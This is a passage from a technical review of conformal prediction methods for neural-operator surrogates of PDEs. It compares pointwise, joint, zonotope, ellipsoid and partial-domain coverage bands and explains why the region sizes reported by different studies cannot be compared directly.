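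With 200 fields and α = 0.1, the rule allows the band to miss at most 9.55% of calibration pixels instead of 10%. With the five fields above, no finite threshold satisfies the rule, so the band is infinitely wide.

Without the correction, the same proof guarantees 89.55% average coverage with 200 fields, so little coverage is lost. The variation between calibration sets matters more. The standard deviation of the coverage is about 2.1 percentage points if all pixels in a field miss together, compared with 0.07 points if the 204,800 errors were independent. Chin's coverage of about 89% on 100 test fields is therefore consistent with a true coverage of 90%.

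Gopakumar and colleagues' separate thresholds need no such correction, because each cell has its own guarantee from the n fields.

### Coverage outside the training distribution

Gopakumar and colleagues also report valid coverage on physics absent from the surrogate's training data. In one test, they trained an FNO on fluid simulations with a viscosity of 10⁻³ and applied it at 10⁻⁴, where the flow is more complex. Coverage was 90.1%. Theory predicts valid coverage here because they also calibrated at 10⁻⁴. Calibration data and new data must be exchangeable, but the training data can come from any distribution.

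Calibrating in a new setting requires new solver runs or measurements, and a surrogate that predicts badly there gets wide bands. For simulated plasma density, the mean band width was 0.062 for a large network with no plasma in its training data, and 0.015 for a smaller version trained further on plasma simulations. Gopakumar and colleagues calibrated the smaller network on the same fields used for its further training. They argue that this is justified because the network will be used only in that domain. But a network usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data, so the proof of coverage no longer applies. Measured coverage was still 89.8%, so reusing the data did little harm in this test.

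Coverage can fail when the new data differ from the calibration data. Gopakumar and colleagues calibrated a surrogate for camera images of plasma in a fusion device, and its coverage fell when they tested it on discharges with a different profile from the calibration discharge. Their global weather test relies on an approximation, because the forecasts are far from independent. A new forecast starts every 12 hours and runs for ten days, so neighbouring forecasts cover much of the same weather.

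Predicting further into the future than the calibration data reach is another form of this problem. Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs*, study a known correction for changing distributions. It lowers the guaranteed coverage by roughly the total variation distance, which is 0 if the change is undetectable and 1 if the data reveal it with certainty. For a field with independent Gaussian values of unit variance at p grid points, whose mean drifts by δ between calibration and use, the distance is

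2Φ(δ√(p/2)) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With a drift of only 0.1, the distance is 0.22 for 16 grid points, 0.52 for 100 and 0.98 for 1,024. A 90% guarantee falls to about 68%, then to 38%, and finally to nothing. Actual coverage may be much better than this worst-case bound.

Refining the grid makes the drift easier to detect because every point adds evidence. Stiller and colleagues prove that, for the heat equation with a standard random starting field, the distance in function space between any two different times is 1. They recommend calibrating on a coarser grid or only on the part of the domain that matters. For linear equations with Gaussian starting fields, they reweight the calibration examples exactly, which restores the guarantee at future times, but the bands can become infinitely wide as the grid becomes finer.

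### A band for the largest scaled error

The maximum score that gives boxes joint coverage also works for fields. Wang, Gang and Deng (2026) apply it in *Operator learning for the 2D incompressible Navier-Stokes equations* to a fluid's vorticity, or local rate of rotation, over a whole grid and several time steps. They divide the error at each point k by σₖ, the estimated uncertainty of the prediction there, and take the largest result as the field's score. At point k, the band extends qσₖ on either side of the prediction, where q is the calibrated threshold.

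To estimate σₖ, Wang and colleagues train two FNOs, one on the original simulations and one on the same simulations with a little random noise added to the outputs. A large difference between the two predictions indicates that the training data leave the output uncertain there, so the band should be wide. They average the difference over a window of 15 by 15 grid points. They also set a minimum for σₖ, because a value near zero would give even a small error a very large score.

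The second network adds training time but needs no extra simulations. UQNO, a 2024 method by Ziqi Ma and colleagues, trains a separate network to predict the errors and needs data set aside for it. Wang and colleagues report that, with the same total amount of data, their bands were substantially narrower than those from UQNO and two other methods, and joint coverage stayed at the target.

Gopakumar and colleagues preferred pointwise bands partly because they thought existing joint methods did not scale to many outputs. A joint method based on the maximum error avoids this problem, because computing the maximum takes one pass over the errors. Its main drawback is the width of the band. For independent Gaussian errors at 4,096 points, a 90% joint band extends 4.21 standard deviations either side of the prediction, compared with 1.645 for a pointwise band. Smooth errors behave more like a smaller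 number of independent patches, and with 50 patches the joint band would extend about 3.1 standard deviations.

### Nested zonotopes in a few dimensions

A joint band includes every field between its limits, even one that jumps from the lower limit to the upper at neighbouring points. If the surrogate's errors are always smooth, such fields add volume to the region without improving coverage. In *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models*, Ander Gray and colleagues exclude most of them by describing the errors with a few typical patterns.

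1. Apply a singular value decomposition to a set of error fields. This finds the patterns that explain the most variation, and each error field becomes a short list of coefficients.
2. Enclose the coefficients in a zonotope (a box or a slanted, symmetric polytope), and choose a central point p inside it.
3. Shrink the zonotope towards p to create a nested family. If the original has centre c and generators gⱼ, the member at level t has centre (1−t)c + tp and generators (1−t)gⱼ. At t = 0 it is the full zonotope and at t = 1 only the point p.
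4. For each calibration error, find the largest t at which the zonotope still contains it. Then choose the member of the family that contains the required share of calibration errors.
5. Map this zonotope back to the grid and add it to the surrogate's prediction.

The last step is an exact matrix multiplication. For an FNO that predicts a one-dimensional fluid at 1,024 points, Gray and colleagues kept 32 patterns. They used 1,025 error fields for the decomposition and 500 for calibration. Calibration took 75 seconds, and computing each new region took 0.02 seconds.

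The discarded patterns also contain some error. Gray and colleagues bound it with a fixed box that encloses all calibration errors in those directions. They argue that the guarantee is unaffected because a box containing every calibration error changes none of the scores. But the box is built without the error on the new input, so that error can fall outside it.

With 500 calibration errors, a new error falls outside their range in any given direction with probability 2/501. If the 992 discarded directions in the example were independent, only about 2% of new errors would be inside the box in all of them. Measured coverage was between 88.6% and 91.4%, so no such drop occurred in the tests, but the proof has a gap. One way to close it is to fit the box on separate data and scale it together with the zonotope during calibration.

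Gray and colleagues compared their sets with a joint band that divides each error by its standard deviation at that point. The table gives the average area of two-dimensional projections of each set at a target coverage of 90%. Measured coverage was between 86% and 91.4%.

| Surrogate | Joint band | Rotated box | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional fluid (Burgers' equation) | 3.96 | 0.293 | 0.191 |
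| Wave on a surface | 35,880 | 0.0057 | 0.0053 |
| Two-dimensional fluid | 92,510 | 34.2 | 35.3 |

The wave result exaggerates the weakness of joint bands. If the projections are onto pairs of grid points, an area of 35,880 means a typical width of about 190, for a wave that starts with a height of 1. The standard deviation is likely close to zero at some points, so a small error there produces a huge score and widens the band everywhere. A minimum scale like the one Wang and colleagues use would prevent this, and even a band of constant width would probably be far smaller. The Burgers result, where the zonotope's area was about a twentieth of the band's, is more plausible evidence that following the error patterns reduces the region's size.

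At the 90% target, ellipsoids had the smallest volume on three of five tasks with 2 to 18 outputs. The ellipsoid method gave no results for the full fields.

### Ellipsoids on basis coefficients

Ellipsoids become practical for functions if they, too, are built on a short list of coefficients. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression*, do this for outputs that are probability densities, such as the distribution of house prices in a city. They write each density as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, for example waves of increasing frequency, and keep the first t coefficients. With predicted coefficients θ̂ and observed coefficients θ, the score is

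s = √(Σⱼ wⱼ² (θⱼ − θ̂ⱼ)²).

The weights wⱼ increase with frequency, so the ellipsoid is narrow in the directions that would make the function jagged. Users can see what the region contains by sampling random functions from it. When uncertainty varies with the input, another version sets the threshold from the calibration examples whose inputs are most similar to the new input.

The method could also work for temperature or flow fields, although Tran and colleagues did not test it on them. A user could turn the ellipsoid into a joint band, because at each location z the functions in the ellipsoid differ from the prediction by at most q√(Σⱼ βⱼ(z)²/wⱼ²), where q is the threshold and the βⱼ(z) are the values of the basis functions at z.

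The guarantee covers the shortened sum, not the full function. Tran and colleagues limit the difference with a smoothness assumption, that Σⱼ wⱼ²θⱼ² is below some constant A for the true function. If the method discards only coefficients with weights above R, the discarded part has a root-mean-square size of at most √A/R on a domain of unit size. One could enlarge the region by this amount if A were known. For densities, there is a further error because the observed coefficients come from a finite sample.

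### Covering most of the domain

One difficult point can make a joint band very wide. Stent and Boullé (2026), in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*, give a guarantee between pointwise and joint coverage. With probability at least 1−α, the band contains the true solution on at least a fraction 1−γ of the domain.

A second network estimates the size of the error at each point. The method divides the true error by this estimate and sorts the ratios within each calibration field. With γ = 0.1 on a 64 by 64 grid, the field's score is the 3,687th smallest of its 4,096 ratios. Multiplying the estimated errors by the usual conformal threshold of these scores gives the band. In at least 90% of new fields, the band misses at most 409 points. If γ is less than one divided by the number of grid points, the score is the largest ratio and the band has joint coverage.

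With α = γ = 0.1, the band could miss 10% of the points in nine fields out of ten and all the points in the tenth. It would then miss 19% of points on average, so the guarantee does not imply 90% pointwise coverage. Nor does 90% pointwise coverage imply the guarantee, because the band could still miss slightly more than 10% of the points in most fields.

UQNO has the same aim but adds a safety margin for the space between grid points. The margin assumes random evaluation points, whereas neural operators normally use regular grids. For M points, the margin is roughly √(ln(1/α)/(2M)), which raises the required share from 90% to about 99% on a 12 by 12 grid.

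Stent and Boullé compared their method with UQNO, using the same networks and calibration data. On Darcy flow, the slow movement of a fluid through a porous material, UQNO's bands were 2.37 times as wide as theirs on the 12 by 12 grid and 1.16 times as wide on an 84 by 84 grid. On a 60 by 60 grid, their method's coverage was almost exactly the 90% target, while UQNO's was about 98%. On a harder test with a turbulent two-dimensional fluid, UQNO's bands were 1.78 times as wide on the coarsest grid and 1.23 times as wide on the finest.

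### From the grid to the whole function

The coverage proof requires only one score per field, so the field does not have to be a finite vector. Stent and Boullé define the score as the smallest λ for which the ratio of true to estimated error is at most λ on a share 1−γ of the domain. They measure this share by counting points on a grid, or by area for a continuous function.

Calibration on a grid gives a guarantee only for that grid. Calibrating with the continuous score would extend the guarantee to continuous functions, but computing that score requires knowing the true solution everywhere. Stent and Boullé prove that a computable upper bound on the continuous score can be used instead. Suppose the ratio changes by at most K per unit of distance, and each grid point represents a cell of equal area that extends no further than h from it. Adding Kh to the grid score then gives such a bound.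 The difficulty is finding a K that holds for the true solution as well as for both networks.

According to Stent and Boullé, *Split Conformal Prediction in the Function Space with Neural Operators* (2025) calibrates on the grid and assumes that distances between grid vectors match distances between the functions, up to constant factors. Two functions that agree at every grid point but differ in between would violate this assumption, so the paper restricts the possible solutions, for instance to sums of a limited number of waves.

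A neural operator can run on any grid, but its calibration may not carry over from a coarse grid to a finer one. Stent and Boullé calibrated on coarse grids for Darcy flow and measured coverage on a 420 by 420 grid. When they ran the networks directly on the fine grid, coverage was zero for both methods at every calibration resolution. When they interpolated the coarse outputs instead, coverage was near zero for calibration grids up to 42 by 42, and UQNO's safety margin did not help. With interpolation, both methods reached the target coverage once the calibration grid was at least 84 by 84.

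### Why the reported sizes are not comparable

Each study reports size in a different way.

| Study | What the region covers | Measure of size |
|---|---|---|
| Gopakumar and colleagues | Each cell separately | Mean width, normalized units |
| Chin | Pixels on average | Mean width |
| Wang and colleagues | All points at once | Band width |
| Stent and Boullé | A chosen share of points | Mean half-width |
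| Gray and colleagues | All points at once | Mean area of two-dimensional projections |
| Tran and colleagues | The shortened function | Mean threshold |

For a fluid with a viscosity of 10⁻⁴, Gopakumar and colleagues report a band size of 0.381. Stent and Boullé report 0.354, but this measures only one side of the band, so the full width is 0.708. Gopakumar and colleagues also used normalized units, trained their network at another viscosity and guaranteed only pointwise coverage, so the two figures can't be used to judge which method is more efficient.

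Volume is a poor way to compare the sizes of these regions. In the Gaussian example with 4,096 independent points, the joint band is 2.6 times as wide as the pointwise band, but its volume is more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰ times as large. An ellipsoid on 30 coefficients has zero volume in the space of all 4,096 outputs because it has no thickness in the other directions. Its volume in the reduced space depends on how many coefficients the method keeps. In their experiments, Tran and colleagues report the threshold instead of volume because of numerical instability, but the threshold depends on the chosen weights.

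A fair comparison would convert every region into intervals at the grid points and report their mean full width, pointwise coverage, joint coverage and the distribution of missed points. It should also include intervals for quantities that combine many points, because widths at single points do not show whether a region matches the pattern of errors across the field. For 4,096 independent errors with unit variance, the joint band allows an error of up to 4.21 in the field's average, whereas calibrating the average directly gives an interval of ±0.026.
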